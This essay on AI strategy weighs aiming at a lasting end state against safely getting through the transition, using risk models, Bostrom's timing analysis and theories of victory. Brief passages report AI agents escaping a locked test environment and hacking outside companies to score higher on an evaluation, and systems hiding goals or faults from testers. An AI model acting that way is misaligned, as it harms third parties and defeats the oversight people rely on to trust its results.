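# Should AI Strategy Aim at a Stable End State or at Getting Through the Transition?

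## The question and the terms it uses

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies and others should do about artificial intelligence capable enough to change who holds power in the world. Many people who work on it expect a dangerous period ahead, and many also have a picture of the world they want afterwards. They disagree about which of these should guide action now. One approach is to choose a final arrangement for the world, such as one dominant power, a balance among several or a binding treaty, and work backwards to the steps that lead there. Another is to leave the final arrangement open and concentrate on getting through the dangerous period without a major war, a seizure of power or a loss of control over AI systems.

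An *end state* is an arrangement of power and institutions that tends to persist once the world reaches it. The *transition* is the period between the present order and any such arrangement, when power and technology shift quickly. The transition might never end, since one unsettled condition could give way to another.

Real proposals usually mix the two concerns. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues use "strategic vision" to mean a high-level view of how to navigate the transition successfully. They compare how nine such visions deal with three dangers: a takeover by powerful AI systems with their own goals, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and a small group using AI to gather power for itself. The visions differ in how far governments take part, how centralised AI development is and how the great powers deal with one another, so each is partly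 a plan for the transition and partly a description of the end state.

### The technology

*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The US government uses the term more broadly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, so in federal documents the phrase can refer to any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

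*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would let states and societies adapt during it. The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is a loop in which AI systems help with AI research, the research yields better systems, and those systems do the next round of research better. Rendall and colleagues think the loop has arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

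An AI system is *aligned* when the goals it pursues are the ones its designers mean it to have. This is hard to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A system may also earn the reward in a way nobody intended. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This definition of alignment also doesn't specify whose goals the system should serve, so an AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes is aligned with the dictator.

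### Who ends up with power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *singleton* for one kind of end state. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain. An elected world government, a dictator or an AI system could qualify, so forecasting a singleton does not imply that the outcome will be good or bad.

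A *balance of power* is an order in which several powers keep one another from dominating. A binding treaty could put such a balance into writing. If the treaty came with an enforcer that no state could defy, the arrangement would amount to a singleton.

*Decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The holder might use it to found a singleton, share power, or hesitate until the advantage is gone. A lead in AI does not necessarily bring this advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a scenario, the "US National Project", in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of AI development worldwide. The paper lists turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate difficulty from keeping the lead. How hard that step would be is disputed. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that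 advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence.

### Three meanings of "stable"

People who want a stable outcome can mean different things by "stable". An arrangement is *self-enforcing* if no participant gains by departing from it while the others stick to it; game theorists call this an equilibrium. It is *resilient* if it recovers from shocks, such as a coup, a financial crash or a new weapon. And it is *durable* if it lasts a long time, for whatever reason.

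A bank without deposit insurance shows that an arrangement can be self-enforcing and last a long time without being resilient. On an ordinary day, no depositor gains by emptying an account, because the money seems safe and earns interest, so leaving it there is self-enforcing. But if a rumour spreads that the bank is short of cash, each depositor does best to withdraw before the others. The bank then has to sell its assets in a hurry and can fail even if the rumour is false, so the arrangement is not resilient. If no such rumour started, the same bank might last eighty years, and its customers would probably take its age as proof of its strength.

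Rendall and colleagues see a similar mistake in attitudes to nuclear weapons. Because no nuclear war has happened so far, they argue, states and societies behave as if deterrence will succeed forever, although its failure in the long run is a statistical near-certainty. That forecast holds only if the yearly risk does not shrink towards zero. Even a reader who doubts it can accept the narrower point, that a record of survival is evidence of durability up to now and may say little about resilience. (Nuclear strategists also speak of crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by striking first even when war seems likely.)

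A self-enforcing arrangement can be one that everybody dislikes. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone held back. Axios describes the leading AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Their employees wrote in a July 2026 open letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. If that is right, racing is self-enforcing for now, but it is hardly an end state, because every new generation of models changes what the racers can do and where they stand relative to one another. To call something an end state is to predict that it will last, and self-enforcement and resilience are two reasons one might give for that prediction.

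### Two standards and one decision

Under the *end-state standard*, one ranks strategies by how good an arrangement each is likely to produce and how long that arrangement would last. Under the *transition standard*, one ranks them by the chance that the world gets through the transition without a catastrophe.

Let *p* be the probability that the world comes through the transition under a given strategy, and let *v* be the value of the end state that follows. If a catastrophe during the transition counts as zero, the strategy's expected value is *p* × *v*. The end-state standard focuses on *v* and the transition standard on *p*. Anyone who knew both numbers for every strategy could multiply them and would need neither standard. Nobody knows them, so the dispute is largely about which number people can estimate and influence well enough to guide their choice of strategy. The two numbers are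 also linked, because how the transition happens affects the end state. For instance, a transition that involves a war may leave the winner in control.

The two aims can lead to different advice on whether the leading country in AI, taken here to be the United States, should try to widen its lead over its main rival, China. A planner who judges by the end state and hopes for a single world order under American leadership would favor widening the lead, because it brings a decisive strategic advantage nearer. A planner who judges by the transition would see that the same policy gives China a growing reason to attack before it falls too far behind, and leaves developers less time to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues describe both dangers, though they find it hard to predict whether two nuclear-armed states would really fight over AI. If the second planner thinks those dangers serious,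 they would advise leaving the lead as it is, or even letting it narrow.

The planner's advice depends on which end state the planner has in mind. Delaney and colleagues write that increasing the American lead over China "looks less valuable" in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. But many decisions do not depend on the end state. For example, Delaney and colleagues find better cybersecurity at AI developers desirable in almost all of their nine visions.

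The colleague could also favour a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to do extra alignment work at the critical moment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, which also supports having some gap between first and second. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume that China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead for it.

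So the planner and the colleague might agree to build a lead and still disagree about how to use it. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and its developers want to spend eight months of that lead on safety work. The colleague will approve if the delay reduces the danger more than the closer race increases it. The planner will also worry that the remaining four months may be too short to secure the American-led order that the lead was meant to bring about.

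### Dangerous passages and safe ones

A good destination can lie behind a dangerous passage because the steps that lead to it can themselves cause the disaster. Suppose, for argument's sake, that the US National Project would end in a benign and durable order. To get there, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the United States would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep advanced AI away from terrorists, overcome possible limits in hardware or software, avoid building misaligned systems, convert its lead into a decisive advantage, and avoid an authoritarian power grab along the way. Give each of these six a nine-in-ten chance and treat them as independent. The chance that all six go well is then about 53 per cent. The figures are invented, and in reality success at one task would affect the odds at others. Still, the excellence of the final order does nothing to improve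 them. (Writers on catastrophic risk call danger that comes from moving to a new condition *step risk*, as opposed to *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as one remains in a condition.)

The reverse case, a safe passage to a bad destination, is less dramatic and perhaps easier to overlook. A takeoff could happen without war or accident, with every AI system doing exactly what its owners want. If the owners are a small group, they could still end up ruling permanently. That would be a *lock-in*, an outcome, good or bad, that has become very hard to reverse. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests over humanity's. They think it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could sustain totalitarian rule, and they add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. In a milder version, there is no tyrant, and the world peacefully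 reaches a balance of power that is self-enforcing but not resilient and that collapses a generation later.

### The dispute in late 2026

Developers, their employees and governments are now arguing over whether and how to slow work on the most capable AI models, known as the frontier. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in September and called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. China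 called the idea a "Cold War tactic", in the words of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. At the end of September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Days later Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although the White House had by then taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of building one, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei (2026) uses both standards in the essay that accompanied the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier,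 Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is a concern about who ends up in charge. In the same paragraph he wants developers to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down enough" to get through the most treacherous stretch safely.

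## The risk of staying and the risk of crossing

Slowing AI development to delay superintelligence by a few years would give researchers more time to learn how to control it. But during those years the world would remain exposed to nuclear weapons, pandemics and everything else that could destroy it. Comparing these dangers requires the distinction Bostrom drew in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) between state risk, the danger of staying in a condition, and step risk, the danger of leaving it.

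### State risk and step risk

Asteroids are the usual example of a state risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that without a way to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. Some human-made dangers work the same way. Bostrom mentions that the longer the international system lasts with no authority above individual countries, the greater the cumulative chance of a thermonuclear war.

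A step risk ends once the change that causes it is complete. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this transition risk in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom compares a step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Launching a superintelligence could be a step of this kind. If the takeoff is fast, the risk would depend on how well people had prepared, and perhaps hardly at all on whether the takeoff lasts twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

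State risk is a reason to hurry only if the next state is safer than the present one. At 0.2% a year, the risk adds up to about 10% over fifty years and about 5% over twenty-five, so leaving in half the time roughly halves it.

Step risk by itself gives no reason to hurry or to wait. If launching a superintelligence carries a 20% risk this year and would carry the same risk in thirty years, delaying the launch does not change the danger. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make the launch safer. It can also do harm, for instance if computer hardware keeps improving during the delay and makes the eventual takeoff more abrupt.

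In 2014 Bostrom thought there were strong reasons to expect the step to superintelligence to become safer over several decades. He also judged the existing state risk to be low, because an existential catastrophe within a decade would be very unlikely if technology stood still. A decade's delay would therefore add little risk. He did see a case for speed, because superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not make superintelligence any safer. A world that builds superintelligence first therefore avoids facing nanotechnology without that protection.

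How much a year of delay improves safety depends on the problem. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Preparing for it would mean learning to avoid war, which may take decades of experience however clever people are. He argues that controlling a superintelligence depends more on foresight and theoretical insight. Safety then depends on how much good work researchers finish before launch, so a delay helps little if nobody does that work.

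Kenzi Amodei disputed the low estimate of state risk, in an argument reported in *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on the book. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something seems to stop almost every one. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a rogue superintelligence, since a superintelligence could itself spread visibly through space. That would point to unknown dangers that strike before AI arrives, and would make waiting more dangerous. The obstacle might equally lie in the past, for example in the origin of life, in which case the lack of visible civilisations is not evidence about the risks of the coming century.

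Some human-made dangers are state risks. Nuclear arsenals, for example, pose a danger that accumulates for as long as they exist. Such cases make one inference in an EA Forum post look shaky. The post notes that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made ones step risks, and it infers that most existential risk comes from transitions because human-made risks make up by far the larger share.

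### How long to wait: a worked model

Suppose that the world faces a 0.2% risk of catastrophe in each year before superintelligence. Launching it today would carry a 20% risk, and every ten years of preparation cut that risk in half. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If the launch comes after T years, the chance of surviving both the wait and the crossing is

S(T) = e^(−0.002T) × (1 − 0.2e^(−0.0693T))

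The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait. In the second, 0.2e^(−0.0693T) is the risk of crossing after waiting T years. The constant 0.0693 is (ln 2)/10, so the risk halves every decade.

| Years of waiting | Surviving the wait | Surviving the crossing | Surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| 20 | 96.1% | 95.0% | 91.3% |
| 28 | 94.6% | 97.1% | 91.8% |
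| 40 | 92.3% | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 81.9% | almost 100% | 81.9% |

The best time to launch is when the risk removed by another year of waiting equals the risk it adds. If x is the crossing risk remaining at that time, another year of preparation reduces it by about 0.0693x. The same year exposes the world to a further 0.2% risk, which matters only if the crossing would have succeeded, so it lowers the chance of survival by 0.002(1 − x). Setting the two equal gives x = 0.002/0.0713, or about 2.8%. The crossing risk takes ln(0.2/0.028)/0.0693 ≈ 28 years to fall from 20% to that level. The chance of survival is then about 92%, compared with 80% for crossing at once.

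Any wait between twenty and forty years comes within one percentage point of the best result, so a planner who accepted these assumptions would not need to find the exact best year. The large losses come from not waiting at all or from waiting a century.

The answer is much more sensitive to the state risk. If that risk were above about 1.7% a year, crossing immediately would be best, even with a one-in-five chance of disaster. If it were only 0.02% a year, the best wait would be about 61 years. The model also assumes that preparation keeps lowering the crossing risk on schedule, which is optimistic for research on an unsolved problem.

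### Risk after arrival

So far the model includes no risk after the crossing. But an end state would have some yearly risk, which adds up over a long period. The chance of surviving 1,000 years after the crossing is about 37% if the risk is 0.1% a year, and about 99% if it is 0.001% a year.

Humanity's chance of surviving the whole period is its chance of surviving the crossing multiplied by its chance of surviving the years that follow. Over 1,000 years, a careful crossing into the riskier end state gives 0.92 × 0.37, or about 34%, while a reckless crossing into the safer one gives 0.80 × 0.99, or about 79%. Over fifty years the careful crossing does better, at about 87% compared with 80%. The two strategies are equal at roughly 140 years after arrival.

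A safer crossing therefore matters more over the next few generations, and a safer end state matters more over the next few thousand years. This compares only the benefits, and reducing the yearly risk of an end state a hundredfold might be far harder than arranging a 28-year wait, or impossible to plan for.

The best time to cross also depends on the risk after arrival. If the old condition carries a risk of 0.2% a year and the new one 0.1%, leaving a year earlier lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. The wait that gives the best chance of surviving to a fixed date far in the future then grows from 28 years to about 38. The more dangerous the new condition is, the longer it makes sense to wait, and if it were as dangerous as the old one, there would be no safety reason to cross.

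### Counting only people alive today

In the worked model, the risk of waiting is the chance that something destroys humanity in the meantime. Individuals face a much higher risk, because they can also die of ordinary causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks for the best launch date from the standpoint of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, where refusing the operation is also dangerous.

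His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. The limit is this high because the assumed lifespan is so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

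In the next model, the launch can be delayed for safety research. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, while research lowers the launch risk at a steady rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk is no higher than (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This threshold is about 26% if the crossing risk starts at 20% and halves every ten years, as in the worked model. The risk is below the threshold from the beginning, so the best wait is zero instead of 28 years. Nearly all of this change comes from the higher risk of waiting, which is 2.5% a year instead of 0.2%. A starting crossing risk of 50% would justify a wait of about ten years.

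Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. Very fast research lowers the risk so soon that a long wait is unnecessary, while very slow research lowers it too little to justify waiting. The worked model gives similar results. The best wait would be about ten years if preparation halved the crossing risk every two years, but waiting would not be worthwhile if halving the risk took a hundred years.

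People who care less about the distant future put less value on centuries of extra life, so it makes sense for them to wait longer to launch, unless life after it would be so much better that they would want it sooner. Most people would also refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and allowing for that caution lengthens the wait. Giving priority to the worse off shortens it, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

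Bostrom's practical advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes mainly from a model that divides the time before launch into two periods. In the first, nobody yet has a system capable enough to launch, and safety research makes moderate progress. In the second, the system exists but its developers hold it back. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months of this second period, because researchers can then examine the real system and use its abilities to help them. Progress stays fast for perhaps another year and then slows. A pause is most valuable while progress is fast, and for many settings of the model the best pause lasts months or a few years. In some versions, it is even worth hurrying through the first period to reach this faster progress sooner.

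A further version adds safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

The argument depends entirely on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom supports with plausible reasons but no measurements. If a capable system could hide its faults from its testers, the early weeks would yield much less progress than he expects. The pause itself could also be dangerous. He notes that systems just short of the threshold might spread the ability to make bioweapons, or raise the stakes between countries enough to trigger a major war. Either risk would be a reason to keep the pause short.

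He is also wary of badly run pauses. One that comes too early may seem pointless afterwards and leave the public unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries, or into secret programmes. If researchers keep improving hardware and algorithms while large training runs are on hold, AI may advance abruptly when the pause ends. And a pause meant to be short could become a permanent ban.

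The danger of a pause depends on who does the pausing. If a leading developer uses its own lead for safety work, no new enforcement is needed, and the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, though he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but an exemption for national security could push development into the military. An international ban with good verification might close that loophole, but if it outlived its purpose, development could not continue anywhere, and its enforcers might gradually acquire totalitarian powers. Bostrom does not derive a particular policy from the models.

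Critics object most to counting only people who already exist. Under that approach, extinction is bad because of the deaths it involves, and the loss of every later generation does not make it worse. Critics argue that this approach, combined with the assumption that superintelligence is the only likely route to very long lives, practically determines the answer in advance. The approach may also misdescribe what living people want, since many of them care whether humanity continues after they die.

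Suppose one launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone, while another is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% extremely long lives. The expected years of life are the same, so the simplest model ranks the two launches equally. But the survivors of the second could have descendants and rebuild, while the first would probably leave nobody. Anyone who gives future generations even a little weight should think the first launch is worse than the second, which most people would already find monstrous.

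The models also leave out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, and they give only a limited role to other ways of extending life. Bostrom does write, though, that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years even without superintelligence, it might make sense to delay the launch for fifty years.

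He treats the person-affecting view as one perspective among several and leaves the impersonal view, which counts possible future people, for later work. One defence of this choice is that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on distant future generations. But they don't ignore those generations completely, and even a small weight on future people could matter a great deal if there are enough of them.

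### How low the risk would have to fall

People who count future generations often mean far more than the next 1,000 years, and over that long even a modest ongoing risk becomes fatal. Some strategists aim for what Ord calls *existential security*, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. This sets a very demanding limit on risk, as Ord's example, quoted in *What is existential security*, shows. If the risk held steady at 1% a century, humanity could expect to last about another 100 centuries. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A constant risk could also be low enough if it were tiny. One in 100 trillion a year, for instance, adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

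The philosopher David Thorstad uses similar arithmetic in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) to show that a high existential risk, if it continues, makes a vast future unlikely. This challenges an argument often made by the people who most want to reduce the risk, that doing so must have astronomical value because the risk is high now and the future could be vast. If each century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That is the value of four centuries at a risk of 20% a century, and of almost a thousand at 0.1%.

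Suppose people in this model cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, while later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries (this one and the expected four after it), so the cut is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 of a century. If the risk in every century is instead 2%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the cut is again worth a tenth of a century. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival more, but survival is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

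The calculation gives an astronomical value only if the risk is high for a while and then drops steeply, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He shows that the dangerous period has to be short and the risk afterwards very low. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that, the same cut of a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. If the risk drops only to 1%, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead of two, the cut is worth about three centuries, even with a drop to 0.01%.

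*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how low existential risk must stay for humanity to have a vast future. For even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century throughout. Thorstad doubts that people living today can do much about the danger a thousand or a million centuries from now. An end state that persisted would be one way to do so, which is much of why lasting arrangements appeal to people with very long horizons.

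Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting a steep drop and finds them weak. The first is that humanity might become wiser, for example by acting as a single community. But a country with 5% of the world's population would be protecting at most twenty times as many people if it considered everyone's interests, and the argument requires an improvement of several orders of magnitude. The second is that growing wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety, as Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 economic model. But that model treats consumption as the source of risk, while most pessimists worry about risks from new technology, and it assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally. The third is that settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates total natural risk at only about one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for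 all existential risk.

He leaves aside a fourth reason, that AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by creating a singleton able to manage existential risks. He thought this raised too many questions for one paper, but it is the central case in AI strategy. His argument therefore sets a level of safety that an AI-made end state would have to reach, but leaves open whether any could reach it.

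### Risk per century or risk per transition

Some people who expect the risk to drop reply that a century is the wrong unit. If most of the danger lies in a few changes, they say, it is more natural to ask how risky each change is and what the world will be like after it. Suppose that one launch carries a 50% risk, that there is no other danger, and that nobody knows when the launch will happen. Using a standard rule for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened yet, one might put the chance of a launch in the next century at one in three, which makes the risk for that century about 17%. The estimate falls with each later century but never reaches zero, and 100 centuries from now it is still about 0.01%. It would be hard to name a century by which the danger will have passed. Yet humanity has an even chance of an indefinitely long future, which someone looking only at the risk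 per century might easily miss.

The reply separates doubts about when the risk will drop from doubts about whether it will, but it does not show that the risk will drop. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. Their invention was a transition that the world survived, but the danger remained and has risen and fallen with relations between the nuclear powers ever since. Ord himself, in an interview with Fitch, dates the present dangerous era from the atomic bomb, when the risks that humans create first exceeded the natural ones. Superintelligence could leave a similar lasting danger, for instance if several governments each held AI systems able to destroy the others. The world would then face a new state risk with no obvious end, in addition to the risk of crossing.

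Defenders of the transition view accept that nuclear danger is mostly a state risk, but they say most AI risk is not. They also grant that a vast future requires some arrangement with extremely low risk. If no such arrangement exists, they argue, the future is unlikely to be vast whatever anyone does. If one does exist, trying to reach it is worthwhile as long as the world has a real chance of success, and that chance doesn't have to be high because so much is at stake.

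Critics answer that this treats the possibilities as all or nothing, when the world might settle at an extinction risk of about 1% a century. Humanity could then expect about 100 more centuries, which is longer than recorded history but far from a vast future. Halving that risk would double the expected length of the future, while improving the odds of a safe crossing from 80% to 92% would add only 15%. For someone who looks no more than a hundred years ahead, the safer crossing is worth far more, because halving the risk raises the chance of surviving that long by only about half a percentage point.

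## Three positions: plan from the end, solve problems as they come, or aim at an intermediate state

Over a long enough period, the safety of the end state matters more than the safety of the transition, but it is less clear that anyone today knows enough to choose an end state and steer towards it. Some strategists think people have to try, because otherwise they will work against one another. Others would deal with the worst dangers one at a time and leave the end state to their successors. A third group wants to reach an intermediate state that keeps many good futures possible, and to choose among them later.

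### Planning from the end

The research group Convergence Analysis argued for planning from the end in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024). A theory of victory, a term from military strategy, is a desired outcome, which the group calls the endgame, and a credible account of how to reach it. The group's endgame is existential security from AI, lasting either indefinitely or long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully.

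The argument starts from the premise that a lasting risk adds up, so managing it year after year is not enough. Convergence Analysis also thinks people find it easier to bring about one outcome than to avoid many. It compares this to chess, where beginners often do better by learning one standard arrangement of pieces than by memorising every opening trap. Finally, organisations that don't say what end they have in mind may undo each other's work without noticing. For example, one might encourage contact with Chinese regulators as groundwork for a treaty while another lobbies for export controls to secure an American lead.

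A good endgame has to be secure and leave humanity able to change course. A good strategy has to be plausible and tell people what to do, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The security requirement is looser than it sounds, because Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of hundreds or thousands of years. If the risk is constant, 1,000 years means a 0.1% chance of failure each year, or nearly 10% a century, compared with 1% a century in Ord's example.

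The group's historical case is nuclear weapons, for which scientists and public figures proposed two theories of victory in the 1940s, international control and world government. The physicist Niels Bohr pursued international control by trying to bring the United States and the Soviet Union together before an arms race began. He interested President Roosevelt in the idea, but the attempt failed after a bad meeting with Winston Churchill. Albert Einstein argued for a world government, and Edward Teller, who became known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, did too for a time.

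The other theory relied on the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on every country that would not join it in a close alliance. He thought this might take one or two short wars. Einstein considered this option but rejected it. He thought that forcing the Soviet Union to surrender would require a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, and that even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the winners policing Soviet territory for generations.

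Neither theory succeeded, and the world got deterrence instead. Convergence Analysis does not count deterrence as existential security because it works only if nuclear powers behave rationally. An advocate of planning can argue from this history that the best chance to prevent large arsenals came early, when nobody had a workable plan ready. A sceptic can answer that the world has gone eighty years without a nuclear attack under an arrangement that none of these planners wanted, and that the planner with the most direct route to his end state was prepared to start a war to reach it.

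Convergence Analysis describes three possible theories of victory for AI and does not choose between them. Under a moratorium, countries would agree to indefinitely stop developing AI beyond some threshold. An "AI leviathan" would be a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that enforced safety on everyone else. Defensive acceleration would mean developing protective technology, for example in cybersecurity, faster than dangerous technology until defence had a lasting advantage. One reader proposed a fourth, in which a few powers got along or deterred one another. Another replied that the powers would keep racing for more intelligence, so the standoff would turn into something else within a few years.

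The main difficulty is that choosing an end state requires forecasts nobody can make with confidence. Unlike generals, who can study centuries of failed campaigns, AI strategists have no completed transition to learn from. Convergence Analysis answers that a theory of victory can be a set of conditional plans, for example with one endgame if takeoff is slow and another if it is fast. This is sensible, but it loses part of the approach's appeal, because people who expect different scenarios will again be working towards different ends.

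### How much depends on the facts

Most current proposals resemble one of three strategies. In cooperative development, national and international rules help trustworthy developers build aligned systems and spread defences widely, with nobody in sole control. In national advantage, the United States, perhaps with allies, takes over or directs its AI companies, races ahead, and uses the lead to hold off rivals and rogue actors. A global moratorium stops the most advanced development to gain time for safety research.

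If alignment is easy and very powerful AI is decades away, cooperation looks best because regulators have time to build institutions and the world does not have to trust one holder of power. If alignment is easy but very powerful AI is only a few years away, the case for a national lead gets stronger, because there is little time to negotiate and the main danger is that someone else will misuse AI that works as intended. If alignment is very hard, a lead is worth little because the winner would lose control of its own system. When time is short, a moratorium is the only one of these strategies that prevents this. A moratorium could make sense even with easy alignment if very powerful AI were extremely close, since societies would have no chance to prepare for misuse or for the shock to relations between states.

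The choice among the three positions is least settled if alignment is moderately difficult and perhaps five to twenty years remain. AI systems might behave well under testing while concealing other goals, which ordinary product regulation would not detect. But there could still be time to devise something better, so it is hard to rule out any of the three.

Anyone who takes President Trump's recent refusal to work with China on AI safety as lasting policy will expect less from a cooperative strategy, and even less from a moratorium, which requires more cooperation. Some strategies are also easier to abandon than others. A cooperative regime could tighten its rules step by step until they amounted to a moratorium, but a government that had spent years racing for dominance would struggle to persuade its rivals that it now wanted to share control. Someone unsure of the facts therefore has a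 reason to start with cooperation if there is time to try it.

Delaney and colleagues compare nine visions and likewise trace the choice among them to a few uncertain factual questions, including how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states. The preferred vision then determines which policies look valuable. According to BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a course unit on the subject, the comparison also rates each vision for feasibility and for the risks of AI takeover, war and concentrated power. The ratings are subjective, so they are more useful for seeing where people disagree than for choosing one vision.

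Some measures are worthwhile almost regardless of the answers. Better security at AI developers is the clearest example. If thieves can copy a model, a country loses its lead, a moratorium no longer stops everyone, and a carefully regulated company no longer controls who uses its system. Convergence Analysis also suggests raising public awareness and strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, uses "radical optionality" to mean a strategy in which governments aggressively adopt policies that improve safety without hindering innovation much, so that democracies can still make good decisions later.

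These measures let people with different goals work together for now. They help less with choices on which the visions conflict, such as whether to widen the American lead over China. Those choices include some of the most consequential ones.

### Solving problems as they come

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked planning from an ideal in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He described a "utopian engineer" who first decides what the perfect society looks like, then draws up a blueprint and judges every practical step by whether it brings that society closer. Popper preferred the "piecemeal engineer", who looks for and fights the greatest and most urgent evils, mostly by reforming single institutions such as health or unemployment insurance.

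He argues, in part, that nobody understands societies well enough to predict what will happen if a government completely rebuilds one. People can usually see why a small reform failed and reverse it, but when everything changes at once, they cannot tell which change did the damage.

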